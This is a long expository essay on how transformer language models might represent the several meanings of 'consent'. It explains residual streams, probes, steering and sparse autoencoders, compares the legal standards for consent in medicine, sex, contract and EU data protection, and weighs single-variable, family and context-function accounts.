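# How language models represent value words with several meanings, such as consent

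## How a language model represents a word with several meanings

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a stretch of text continues. Many of the words in that text have more than one meaning, and "consent" is one of them. Surgeons, lovers, tenants and websites all ask for consent, though not for quite the same thing. Four sentences will serve as examples:

- Surgical form: "I understand the risks of this operation and I give my consent."
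- Sexual encounter: "Before they had sex, each of them asked for the other's consent."
- Lease: "The tenant may not sublet the flat without the landlord's written consent."
- Cookie banner: "This website will store cookies on your device only with your consent."

A language model turns every word in these four sentences into numbers. It might represent consent with one pattern of numbers in all four, with several patterns, or with no pattern that stays the same from one sentence to the next. To ask precisely which it does, we need to know what happens to a word inside the model.

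### From one token to four vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, the units it reads. A token can be a whole word, often with the space in front of it, a fragment of a word, or a punctuation mark. Models differ in how they split text. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". For simplicity, we assume that " consent", with its leading space, is a single token. The capitalised "Consent" on a button would then normally be a different token.

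Each token has a number, which is its address in a table. The table holds one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary, so all four sentences start from the same vector for " consent". Training adjusts that vector over many occurrences of the word, so it can reflect what they share. Svozil (2026) points out in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* that this vector is a starting point and not yet the meaning of any one occurrence.

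Older systems went no further. Word2vec, from 2013, had one vector per word for all its uses, and under one mathematical model of text such a vector comes close to a weighted average over the word's senses, a sense being one established meaning of a word. Svozil writes the average out for "bank". For "consent" it would be:

v(consent) ≈ p₁·v(medical) + p₂·v(sexual) + p₃·v(contract) + p₄·v(data protection)

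The weights p are the shares of the four senses in the training text and add up to 1. This vector does not depend on the surrounding sentence, so it is the same whether the word appears in a lease or a cookie banner.

Today's models are almost all transformers, and a transformer passes the lookup vector through a stack of processing steps, the layers. GPT-3 has 96 of them. Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which mixes in information from other words. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes the procedure: the model computes three shorter vectors for every token, a query, a key and a value, then compares the query of one token with the keys of the others. Where query and key match well, the other token gets a high weight. The model adds up the values in proportion to these weights. A layer runs many such operations, or heads,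 side by side. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, write the output of one head at position i as

output at i = W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_V · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the current vector of token j, Aᵢⱼ is the weight of token j for position i, and W_V and W_O are matrices learned in training that stay the same for every text. The weights A change with the text, so the vector for " consent" can take in information from "tenant" and "sublet" in the lease sentence and from "website" and "cookies" in the cookie banner.

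Attention can bring a token information only from itself and earlier tokens. That is why, in all four examples, the words that show which meaning is intended come before "consent". In a sentence that began "Her consent to the operation", the model would have to compute the vector for "consent" without using the word "operation", which indicates the medical meaning.

The second part of a layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token's vector separately. It maps the vector into a larger space, applies a simple non-linear function to each coordinate, and maps the result back to the original space. The coordinates of the larger space are called neurons.

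Neither part replaces the token's vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. After layer ℓ, the vector for a word w in a context c is

h(w, c, ℓ) = e(w) + [a₁ + m₁] + [a₂ + m₂] + … + [a_ℓ + m_ℓ]

where e(w) is the lookup vector and each a and m is what attention and the MLP of one layer add at that token. (Some models also add a vector for the word's position at the start; others bring position in elsewhere.) Before the first layer, h is the same in all four sentences. Subtract the cookie-banner vector from the lease vector at any later layer, and e(w) cancels out: whatever separates the two has come from the layers, and it entered by way of attention, since the MLP has access to one token only. The lookup vector itself stays in the total. As Elhage and colleagues observe, information remains in the residual stream unless a later layer actively removes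 it. Part of what the four vectors share may therefore be nothing more than the spelling of the word.

### Directions, probes and steering

The vector h has 768 numbers in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and can have tens of thousands in large models. A single number seldom has a meaning that a person could name, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed vector u in the residual stream. How far an activation (the vector h at one token and one layer) points along u can encode a property, and is measured by the inner product uᵀ(h − h₀), where h₀ is the zero point. For example, to find a direction from medical to contractual consent, one could average the vectors for " consent" over many hospital forms, average them over many leases, and subtract the first average from the second.

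A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles to one another, and a model has to keep track of many more properties than that. Nearly right angles are easier to come by. Svozil gives the arithmetic: two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 768, and the number of directions that fit within a fixed small overlap grows exponentially with d. The price is cross-talk. If an activation is the sum a·u + b·v, a reading along u gives

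a + b·(uᵀv)

that is, the value one wanted plus a leak from v. With k properties of similar strength present at once, the leaks typically add up to about √(k/d) of the signal. A direction for medical consent could thus register faintly on text that has nothing to do with medicine, and a weak reading is poor evidence of anything.

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property from activations. For example, one could train a probe on layer 10 activations to distinguish the medical sense of " consent" from the data-protection sense. If it succeeds, the information is present at that layer in an easily readable form. Svozil stresses that this does not prove the model uses it.

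To find out what information a model uses, researchers change its activations while it runs. Steering, as *SLAM* (2026) defines it, means adding a direction to the activations to change the output. Activation patching means copying an activation from one run into another to see whether the output changes accordingly. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, patching from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum makes the model complete the Colosseum prompt with "Paris" instead of "Rome". One could similarly copy the vector at " consent" from the lease into the cookie banner and see whether the continuation becomes more about landlords. If it did not, the test would not show where the sense is represented, because the model might be getting it directly from the vectors at "website" and "cookies", which the patch does not change.

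### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A probe requires someone to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not, which accounts for much of its appeal. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first, usually one layer at a time. Its task is to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the form that Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, use, with small changes of notation:

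h ≈ b + f₁(h)·d₁ + f₂(h)·d₂ + … + f_M(h)·d_M

The bias b is a constant vector. Each d is a direction of length 1, and each f(h) is a number, zero or greater, that measures how strongly that direction is present at this token. A feature is one entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its activation on each token.

The number of features, M, is far larger than the number of dimensions. The GPT-2 dictionaries in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) have about 32,000 features for 768 dimensions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest had about 34 million features.

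To compute the activations f, the autoencoder multiplies h by a learned matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative results to zero. Training then minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises a bad copy. The second penalises a copy that uses many features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without the second term the autoencoder could simply pass its input through. In the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The rest lies outside the dictionary. It could include some of what separates one sense of a word from another.

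A single word's activation usually breaks down into a mixture of features. Grindrod takes the token "growing" from the opening of *Moby-Dick* in a very small model, an example chosen for its tidiness, and finds four features with a noticeable activation. One responds to "grow" and its forms, at 45 per cent of its maximum. The others are much weaker and respond to the ending "-ing", first-person accounts of passing time, and verbs that involve parts of the body. The token " consent" would probably break down in a similar way, with features for the word, its grammar, the legal or medical tone of the text, and possibly its sense. Grindrod also warns that features that can rebuild an activation are not necessarily parts of the word's meaning. Similarly, if printed words are cut into vertical strips, the same strips can rebuild many different words, though no strip has a meaning.

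The features in the dictionary start out unlabeled. To label one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and ask another language model what they have in common. Some methods also give that model the words that the feature makes more likely to come next. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes one such method at Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each of a very large number of features, and acknowledges that automatic labels are often wrong. To check a label, researchers commonly have a model predict from the label alone how active the feature will be on new text, then correlate the predictions with the actual values. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats the advice to treat labels as hypotheses.

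Neuronpedia's labels for "consent" features don't establish whether a feature is sense-blind, responding alike to all senses of the word, or sense-selective, responding mainly to one. One feature from the first layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B has two labels, which the same labelling model wrote under different instructions. The longer one refers to instances of the word and phrases that contain it, and the shorter is just "consent". (This feature belongs to a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce what one part of a layer does to its input.) The label for a feature in an early layer of the larger Gemma-2-9B mentions ethical approval and informed consent, and the label for one midway through Gemma-2B-IT mentions consensual interactions. These labels are not enough to match the three features to the word in general, its medical sense and its sexual sense,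 because the features come from different models and each label is a guess from a sample of passages. To find out whether a feature is sense-blind or sense-selective, one would have to run sentences like the four above and compare its activations at " consent".

### Polysemous words and polysemantic neurons

Linguists use "polysemy" for one word with several related senses. *Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu, 2025) gives the example of "chicken", which can mean the bird or its meat. In homonymy, unrelated meanings share a spelling, as with the bank of a river and the bank that holds money. A vague word has unclear boundaries. "Bald", for example, has one meaning, but some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

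"Consent" has blurred edges too, but its variety looks more like that of "chicken". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes words with several meanings from words with a single general one, such as "aunt", which covers a mother's sister and a father's sister without being ambiguous between them. (Some linguists also call this generality vagueness.) "Consent" may likewise have one general meaning, agreement to something that would otherwise be off limits, with operations, sex, subletting and cookies just different things to agree to. Whether it does depends partly on how differently law and ethics treat these cases, so calling the word polysemous is a working assumption.

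"Polysemantic" sounds like "polysemous" but describes a neuron or feature that responds to several unrelated things. Templeton and colleagues inspected a random sample of neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they typically became active in several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is that a network with more properties to encode than neurons spreads each property over many neurons, so each neuron helps encode many properties. Minegishi and colleagues distinguish the two terms in a footnote because their test involves both. They take a polysemous word such as "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in another about a gap between teeth, and check whether the most active feature changes with the word's meaning.

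Either phenomenon can occur without the other. A neuron that responded to "consent", cake recipes and chess notation would be polysemantic even if "consent" had only one meaning. A feature that responded to "consent" in all four example sentences and to nothing else would be sense-blind but not polysemantic, since the senses are related. Researchers often call the features of a sparse autoencoder "monosemantic", meaning that each responds to one thing. That thing may be the word itself, so a monosemantic feature does not necessarily stand for one sense of a word.

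### Three candidate answers

We can now state the opening question more precisely. Given the vectors h(consent, c, ℓ) for the four contexts, is there an internal variable, such as a position along a direction, that stands for consent and that the rest of the model uses? There are three main answers.

- The single-variable view: one internal variable stands for consent in every context.
- The family view: a limited set of internal variables stands for consent, roughly one for each sense.
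- The context-function view: the model computes what stands for consent from each context, and no fixed list of senses captures the result.

All three are compatible with the four vectors being different, so a difference between them does not show which is correct. Liu describes a similar division among theories of how people store the senses of a word. In some theories, people store a core meaning that context fills out. In others, they store a list of senses under one entry, or a bare symbol that gives access to a body of knowledge, from which context determines what the word refers to. These theories are about human memory, so they help to state the options for a transformer but are not evidence about how one works.

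How a model represents "consent" matters to a developer who writes "respect consent" into the model's rules and wants to find whatever corresponds to the word inside the model, in order to monitor or change it. Such interventions have worked for other concepts. When Templeton and colleagues forced a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. They also caution that a feature for lying may reflect knowledge about lies and not a tendency to lie. By the same reasoning, a feature that is active wherever a text mentions consent may have nothing to do with respecting it.

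If a single variable represents consent in all contexts, one monitor could cover both a hospital assistant and a program that writes cookie banners. If the model instead has a family of related variables for different contexts, a monitor built from hospital texts could miss consent in cookie banners entirely, and changing the medical variable might not affect the others. If the model works consent out from each context, there may be no fixed direction to monitor, and the developer would have to test the model's behaviour in each kind of situation.

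## What consent means in medicine, sex, contract and data protection

Whether a model needs one variable for consent or several depends partly on how much people's uses of the word differ. Law is a good place to check because courts and legislators have had to write down what counts as consent. Their rules for medicine, sex, contract and data protection differ even on whether a person can withdraw it. The standards below come mostly from the United Kingdom and the European Union, with some American contract law. Some standards differ in other countries.

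### The four standards

The leading British case on medical consent is the Supreme Court's judgment in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (The National Archives, 2015). Mrs Montgomery was pregnant, and a vaginal delivery carried a risk of about 9 to 10 per cent that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. As a matter of policy, her obstetrician did not tell her about this risk, because patients who knew of it would ask for a caesarean.

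The court held that the doctor should have told the patient about the risk. An adult of sound mind is entitled to decide which treatment to undergo, and a doctor needs the patient's consent before interfering with their body. The doctor must also take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The probability of a risk does not by itself determine whether it is material. In an Australian case on which the judges relied, the patient was already blind in one eye, and the risk was blindness in the other.

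The doctor's duty to inform the patient has exceptions for emergencies in which the patient cannot decide, and for information that would seriously damage her health. A signed form does not fulfil this duty if the patient could not understand the explanation. Older British case law left disclosure largely to medical opinion, so "informed consent" can imply rather different duties in a text from the 1980s and one from 2020.

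Under section 74 of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* (2003), which applies in England and Wales, a person consents to sex if they agree by choice and have "the freedom and capacity to make that choice". The updated text in *Sexual Offences* (2024) has the same wording. The definition covers freedom and capacity but not information, which is central to the medical standard. Jarvis (2017) points out this gap by comparing the definition with the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that a person must be competent, free and informed to consent.

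Consent in this sense is a fact about what the person chose, whether or not anyone else could tell. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Rape and Sexual Offences*, a guide for prosecutors, cites a 1998 appeal confirming that a complainant need not have communicated a lack of consent. In a 2009 House of Lords judgment, available on the case-law database BAILII, the same principle means that a woman who chooses not to consent but cannot communicate her choice because of a physical disability has not consented. The defendant's belief is a separate question, and he is guilty only if he did not reasonably believe that she consented.

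CALI's *Contract Formation*, an American casebook chapter, starts from the principle that contractual obligations rest on consent. It explains that courts used to look for a "meeting of the minds" but now look at what the parties outwardly did, an approach called the objective theory of contract. In *Contracts in United States Common Law*, Davis (2017) gives the example of a buyer who signs a document to purchase a new flat, honestly believing that it only reserves the flat for him. Unless the seller misled him, under the objective theory he has bought the flat, because a reasonable person would take his signature as assent. He would owe nothing if contracts required a meeting of the minds.

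English law follows the same theory. In *RTS Flexible Systems Limited v Molkerei Alois Müller Gmbh & Company KG*, two companies negotiated a long written contract for automated production lines. One clause stated that the contract would take effect only when both had signed and exchanged it, which they never did. RTS started work anyway, Müller paid 70 per cent of the agreed £1,682,000, and in August 2005 the two changed the delivery plan. The Supreme Court concluded that by then they had a binding contract. An RTS employee testified that he had thought nothing would be enforceable until the contract was signed, but his private belief did not affect the result.

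(The lease among our four example sentences involves a different use of the word. A landlord who consents to a subletting gives permission under a contract that already exists, whereas the buyer of the flat enters into a contract. "Contractual consent" can mean either.)

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), the EU's main privacy law, has the most detailed of the four standards. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), from the European Data Protection Board, a body of EU privacy regulators, explains that consent is informed only if people know at least who is collecting the data, which data, for what purposes, and that they can withdraw. Where relevant, they must also know about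 automated decisions and the risks of sending the data abroad. Article 7 of the GDPR adds that the organisation must be able to prove that it obtained consent.

Data protection law strictly requires consent to be "freely given". According to the European Data Protection Board, a website that hides its content until the visitor clicks "Accept cookies" does not obtain valid consent, because the visitor has no real choice. Neither does a photo editor that won't work unless users share their location for advertising. Employers can rarely rely on their employees' consent, since few employees can refuse without fear of consequences. Contract law has no comparable rule, so employment contracts bind people who sign them under the same inequality.

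| | Medical treatment | Sex | Contract | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may consent | An adult of sound mind | A person with the freedom and capacity to choose; for several offences against children, consent is irrelevant | A party with legal capacity | The person whose data it is; for online services offered to children, from age 16 (EU countries may go down to 13), and below that a parent |
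| What the other side must disclose | Material risks and reasonable alternatives | The definition lists nothing | Terms must be reasonably certain; generally no duty to volunteer other facts | At least identity, purposes, type of data and the right to withdraw |
| Form | A decision after a comprehensible explanation; a signature alone is not enough | None; what counts is the person's choice | Words or conduct that a reasonable person would take as assent | A statement or clear affirmative action |
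| Withdrawal | Yes; the patient may refuse further treatment | Yes, at any moment | An offer, until the other side accepts it; not a formed contract | At any time, as easily as giving consent |
| Effect of deception | Hiding a material risk can be negligence; a lie about the nature of the procedure can invalidate consent | No consent if the lie concerns the nature or purpose of the act, or if the liar impersonates someone the person knows; other lies count only if closely connected to the act | Fraud can release the deceived party | Consent is invalid |

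The entries on deception differ more than the table can show. The prosecutors' guide describes a 2020 appeal, *R v Lawrance*, in which the court asked whether a lie was closely connected to the physical performance of the sexual act. A lie about wearing a condom is. A lie about being infertile is not, so the other person's consent stands in law, however much the lie mattered to her. By contrast, the Board's guidelines treat consent as invalid if a website fails to tell its visitors what it will use their data for. In contract, the usual effect of fraud is that the victim may choose to cancel or to keep the bargain. (Ordinary speakers do not necessarily judge deception as these courts do, and what models make of it is a question about transfer between senses.)

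### Changing one's mind

The standards differ most clearly on the withdrawal of consent. The Board's guidelines describe a music festival that sells tickets online and asks each buyer for consent to marketing messages. Suppose a woman buys a ticket, clicks "Yes" to the marketing, and regrets both a day later.

Under Article 7(3), she can withdraw her consent at any time. The organisers must then stop using her details for marketing, though messages they have already sent remain lawful. If they have no other legal ground for keeping the data, they must delete it. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it. In the Board's example, customers can withdraw only by telephoning a call centre between 8 am and 5 pm on business days. The call is free, but it takes more effort than the single click they used to give consent, so the festival is in breach.

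By contrast, she could revoke her order for the ticket only until the seller accepted it. Under the American rules that Davis reproduces, an acceptance sent in a manner the offer invites takes effect as soon as it leaves the sender's hands, even if it never arrives, unless the offer provides otherwise. From then on there is a contract, and changing her mind does not undo it. If she refuses to pay, she is in breach. Because ordinary contract law has no cooling-off period, legislators have added one for many online consumer purchases, but it commonly excludes tickets for a fixed date.

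The festival may now hold her name and email address on two grounds. The organisers need them to perform the contract, and she consented to their use for advertising. Withdrawing her consent removes only the second ground. Under the Board's guidelines, organisations must keep the two grounds separate, and an organisation that has relied on consent cannot quietly switch to another ground when the person withdraws it.

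Withdrawal of consent to sex takes effect at once. Section 79(2) of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* defines penetration as a continuing act from entry to withdrawal, so a man who had consent at the start can commit rape if he continues after he becomes aware that it has ended. An earlier promise does not change this, so two people who agreed in writing to have sex on Friday would each still be free to refuse.

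Contracts are binding because people use them to plan around what others will do, as RTS did when it built production lines for Müller. A contract that lapsed when one side lost interest would be useless for that. Consent to sex can be withdrawn because it gives a person control over what happens to their own body now, and they would lose that control if earlier consent bound them.

A volunteer in a clinical trial gives medical consent when she agrees to take an experimental drug, and she may also consent, sometimes on the same form, to the use of her health data. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 3/2019 concerning the Questions and Answers* (2019) warns against confusing the two. Consent to the trial protects her dignity and bodily integrity, and it can be valid when her consent to the data use is not. If she is in poor health, the Board considers the imbalance of power too great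 for her to consent freely under the GDPR, so the researchers need another legal ground for processing her data. She can also withdraw one consent without withdrawing the other. If the project relied on her consent to use her data and she withdraws it, research on the data must stop, but the sponsor must still keep the records that safety law requires.

This case is difficult for a language model because both uses of "consent" appear among medical words and concern the same person and the same study, but a lawyer would distinguish them. A model that picked the sense from the general topic of the text would get one of them wrong.

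### One power or several concepts

"Consent" may stand for a single concept even though its conditions differ between domains. A driving licence and a fishing licence also have different conditions, but "licence" means much the same in both. Some philosophers treat consent as a single normative power, an ability to change what other people are allowed or required to do. Consent makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. Each domain then adds its own conditions for when the power works, and these are strict where mistakes do serious harm or pressure is common.

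Heidi Hurd's "The Moral Magic of Consent" (1996) is a well-known statement of the view that consent is the same thing in every domain. Hurd argues that consent matters because it is an exercise of autonomy, and autonomy is exercised by the will. Consent must therefore be a state of mind, specifically an intention that the other person do the act. What people say or sign is only evidence of it. In a reply the same year, "The Moral Magic of Consent (II)", Larry Alexander agreed that consent is a state of mind but took it to be a decision to give up one's objection. His version handles reluctant consent better, such as that of a landlord who consents to a subletting while hoping that the tenant never finds anyone.

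The state-of-mind account fits section 74 rather well but fits contract law badly. On either version, the man who thought he was only reserving a flat did not consent to buying it. Hurd or Alexander could accept this and say that contract law holds him to the purchase because of the seller's reasonable reliance on his signature rather than his consent. In that case, the objective theory isn't a theory of consent, and lawyers who describe contracts as based on consent are using the word loosely.

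Consent to an operation removes the surgeon's duty not to operate, but signing a contract creates duties, such as the buyer's duty to pay the price. Philosophers usually treat this as a different power, that of promising. A lease therefore doesn't fit the definition of consent easily, though a landlord's permission to sublet does. If "consent" has a sense separate from the others, the one used in forming contracts is the best candidate.

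In *The Logic of Consent* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Westen takes the rival position that the word covers several concepts. He distinguishes factual consent, which is what a person felt or expressed, from legal consent, which is factual consent that meets the conditions set by law. Both can be understood as an attitude in the person's mind or as an outward expression. He adds imputed consent, a fiction by which the law treats people as having consented when they have not. On this analysis, two people who disagree about whether someone consented may agree on all the facts.

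Section 76 of the English statute uses "consent" in two senses. If a defendant "induced the complainant to consent" by impersonating somebody the complainant knows, it is conclusively presumed that the complainant "did not consent". The section would contradict itself if the word had the same meaning throughout. Under Westen's distinction, the complainant gave factual consent, but that consent has no legal effect. The prosecutors' guide draws a similar distinction between "ostensible" and "true" consent.

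Someone who thinks consent is a single power can reply that ostensible consent is not consent, just as a forged banknote is not a second kind of money. This is a fair reply to the guide, but it works less well for section 76, which uses the verb "consent", without a qualifier, for what the deceived person did.

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp describe a similar ambiguity in medicine, between two senses of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a patient who understands the treatment, and whom nobody controls, intentionally authorises a professional to carry it out. The second is whatever satisfies the rules of a legal system or institution. Either can occur without the other. A mature fifteen-year-old may understand an operation and authorise it where the law does not recognise her authorisation. An adult who signs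 a valid form without reading it may meet the legal rules without understanding the treatment.

Official definitions lean towards one sense or the other. The US National Library of Medicine's definition, reproduced in VIICTR's *Informed Consent*, requires voluntary authorisation with full comprehension of the risks. This is close to the first sense and stricter than most hospitals could meet. *Montgomery* is about what doctors must do, so it is closer to the second, but the judges' remark about signatures shows they did not want the rules to depart too far from what patients actually understand.

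We find the case for several concepts stronger, mainly because of section 76. The concepts it supports are a state of mind, an expression and a legal status, and each can be found in all four domains. A model might have one variable for whether a person is willing, another for whether they said yes and a third for whether the yes is valid, and use all three in every domain. Such a model would fit the family view, but an experiment that looked only for a separate variable for each domain could miss the family.

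### Can one use of the word cover two domains?

Linguists test whether a word has more than one sense by using it once, applying it to two things, and checking whether the sentence sounds odd. "The bank was muddy and charged high fees" sounds like a joke because "bank" would have to mean two things at once.

A single use of "consent" can usually cover several fields without sounding odd. "She consented to the biopsy and to the storage of her scans" is an ordinary sentence, although it joins medicine and data protection, and so is "You need her consent to kiss her and to publish her photograph". "He consented to the operation, the kiss and the cookies" is a little comic because it puts grave and trivial things side by side. "He bought a castle, a goldfish and a stamp" is comic for the same reason, and nobody would conclude from it that "bought" has three meanings.

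Contract formation is again the outlier. "She consented to the operation and to the contract" is grammatical, but the second half suggests that somebody else's contract needed her approval. If the contract were her own, people would normally write that she "agreed to" it or "entered into" it. This is probably because people reserve "consent" for permission in everyday English, and contract theory uses the word in a technical sense.

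So "consent" passes the test that "bank" fails. But words with closely related senses often pass it too. "The school has a leaking roof and an excellent reputation" sounds natural, though the roof belongs to a building and the reputation to an institution. The test therefore cannot show whether "consent" has one general meaning or several related ones.

A second test for ambiguity is whether a statement can be true and false at once. "That is a bank, but it isn't a bank" can be true of a riverside. One could also truthfully say that the volunteer in the clinical trial consented to the trial but did not validly consent under the GDPR. However, the added phrases account for most of this contrast, just as a man can be tall for a jockey and not tall for a basketball player without "tall" being ambiguous. Some philosophers hold that every claim of consent has an implicit contrast like this, which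 would favour the context-function view. Speakers also disagree about what sounds odd, and these judgments are about English. Another language may use different words for a patient's consent and a contracting party's assent.

### Why lawmakers keep the same word

Legislators could have chosen different words for such different standards, but *Polysemy and the Law* (Hemel, 2023) explains why they often prefer not to. Hemel places legal terms on a scale by how close their legal meaning is to their everyday meaning. The scale runs from terms whose two meanings are the same to terms whose meanings have nothing in common, such as "consideration", which in contract law does not mean careful thought. Polysemous terms lie in between. Terms that exist only in law, such as "Roth IRA", an American retirement account, are not on the scale.

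Hemel's main example is "duty" in the law of negligence, which differs from moral duty but is related to it. He imagines courts replacing the word with "doodad". Lawyers would learn the new word quickly, and judges could define it as they liked. But laypeople would no longer have a rough idea of the rule, judges could no longer consult their sense of the ordinary word in hard cases, and a finding that someone had breached a doodad would carry no moral weight. Keeping "duty" but changing its meaning preserves some of that understanding, guidance and moral weight.

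Using ordinary words with special legal meanings also has drawbacks. In a lawsuit over a subway stabbing, New York City correctly argued that, under the city's law, its police had no duty to protect a passenger. A radio reporter afterwards interviewed a man who wondered what the police were for. Hemel compares such terms to robots that look almost human, which disturb people more than robots that look like machines.

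Hemel's account of the differences between legal and everyday language also applies to differences between areas of law. The drafters of the GDPR could have called a click on a cookie banner an "approval event". By calling it consent, they gave users a rough idea of what was at stake and gave the click some of the seriousness that the word has in medicine and sexual ethics. They then needed a long definition to keep the word from meaning too little. The opening words of section 74 provide a similar safeguard by limiting its definition to one part of one Act.

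Representing both what the senses of "consent" share and how they differ should help a language model predict text that uses the word. A model gains little by relating the senses of "bank", which share a spelling by accident, but writers on consent often rely on the connection between its senses. A privacy campaigner who compares a cookie wall to sexual coercion needs readers to apply some of what they think about sexual consent to data protection, while a judge in a contract case needs readers to keep the contractual sense separate. Training text also contains many uses of the word that fail the legal test for their own domain, since websites with cookie walls call the result consent too.

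Developers of AI systems now also write rules in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution*, applies words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" to the company's model, Claude. Anthropic says it does this because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given how large a part human text plays in Claude's training.

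If that expectation is right, a model whose rules use the word "consent" without defining it will interpret it through some mixture of the uses described here. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight with her passport details and then changes her mind. If the flight is already booked, the contract with the airline may still bind her, and the assistant cannot undo it by respecting her withdrawal. She can, however, withdraw her permission to go on using the passport details. An instruction to respect consent gives the right result only if the assistant treats the contract and the permission differently.

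## The view that one internal variable stands for consent in every context

The simplest of the three possible answers is that a model has one variable for consent and uses it in every context. The model would still represent a hospital form and a cookie banner differently in many ways, but the part of the activation that represents consent would be the same for both.

### What the view claims

On this view, some layer of the model has a direction v, of length 1, along which the position of an activation h is

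z = vᵀ(h − h₀)

and z meets two conditions:

- Tracking: z is high when someone in the text has consented and low when they have not, in medicine, sex, contract and data protection alike.
- Use: later layers depend on this same z. If a researcher changes z and nothing else, the model's conclusions about consent change in all four domains.

The activation can come from a word other than "consent". At the end of "She told the surgeon to go ahead", z should be high even though the word never appears, and at the end of "She refused her consent", it should be low. A direction with high values for both sentences would indicate only that the text is about consent.

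A much weaker claim is that some classifier can separate consent texts from other texts. Suppose a model has four unrelated variables, one for each domain, with directions u₁, u₂, u₃ and u₄ at right angles to one another. A probe that reads along

w = u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄

then gets a high value whenever any of the four is active. It could separate the texts almost perfectly, even though the model has no shared variable and the family view is true of it.

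A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In experiments in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes reliably recovered properties that the models could not use for their task. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes testing for use by removing a property from the activations and checking whether the model does worse. A probe may also learn to detect something that only tends to occur with the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses work by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes for true statements. These probes did badly on negated sentences, even after training on the positive versions of those sentences and on other negations. A consent probe could similarly learn to detect formal language rather than consent.

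Even if a model has a single variable for consent, the direction that detects it best may not be the one that changes it best. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) studied truthfulness and sentiment in three open models. They started with the difference between the average activations of two classes, such as true and false answers, and gradually tilted it away from directions in which the activations vary for other reasons. Tilting helps a classifier because it reduces noise. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for classifying. The best classifier for consent may therefore not be v. The single-variable view could still be correct if that classifier steered badly, as long as classification and steering both depended on the same variable.

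### One core meaning for related senses

The single-variable view most resembles core-meaning theories of how people store a word's related senses. Falkum (2015) describes the core as a single, maximally general meaning. Falkum and Vicente cite Ray Jackendoff's analysis of "keep" in *Polysemy*. In his analysis, keeping the money, keeping the car in the garage and keeping the crowd happy all mean causing a state to last, and only the kind of state differs. The core of "consent" might likewise be permission, with only the permitted act differing.

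The main alternative is to store a list of senses for each word, and such a list can become long. Claudia Brugman identified nearly a hundred uses of the preposition "over". *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous* (Trott and Bergen, 2023) cites an estimate that about 84 per cent of English words have several related senses, so storing each sense separately would add many entries.

Experiments on readers give the core-meaning theories some support. People recognise words with related senses faster than words with unrelated ones, and accessing one sense tends to make related senses easier to access. In an eye-tracking study by Steven Frisson, readers found "Mary told me that the book was bound" no harder than "Mary told me that the book was scary", though "book" refers more often to the content than to the object. Frisson concluded that readers first access a general meaning and narrow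 it down later.

Other results fit a list of separate senses better. In a memory experiment by Klein and Murphy, people who had seen "wrapping paper" were worse at recognising "paper" in "liberal paper" than in "shredded paper". A core meaning can also be hard to specify. One proposal for "rabbit" includes both "animate" and "meat", but Falkum and Vicente point out that a running rabbit is not meat and a cooked one is not animate. They suggest that the core could be a cluster of features, most of which are present in most uses. Trott and Bergen's two experiments favoured a mixed theory, with distinct senses inside a continuous space of meanings. *Offline dominance and zeugmatic similarity normings of variably ambiguous words* adds that words with related senses do not form a uniform group. Results for "paper" may therefore not apply to "consent".

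"Consent" looks like a better candidate for a core meaning than "rabbit", because most of its uses concern permission. Its use in contract formation fits least well, as it did in the linguistic tests. But all these experiments studied people. A transformer starts every occurrence of " consent" from the same lookup vector, but this does not show that it stores a core meaning, because it does the same for "bank", whose senses have no core in common.

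### What a model would save

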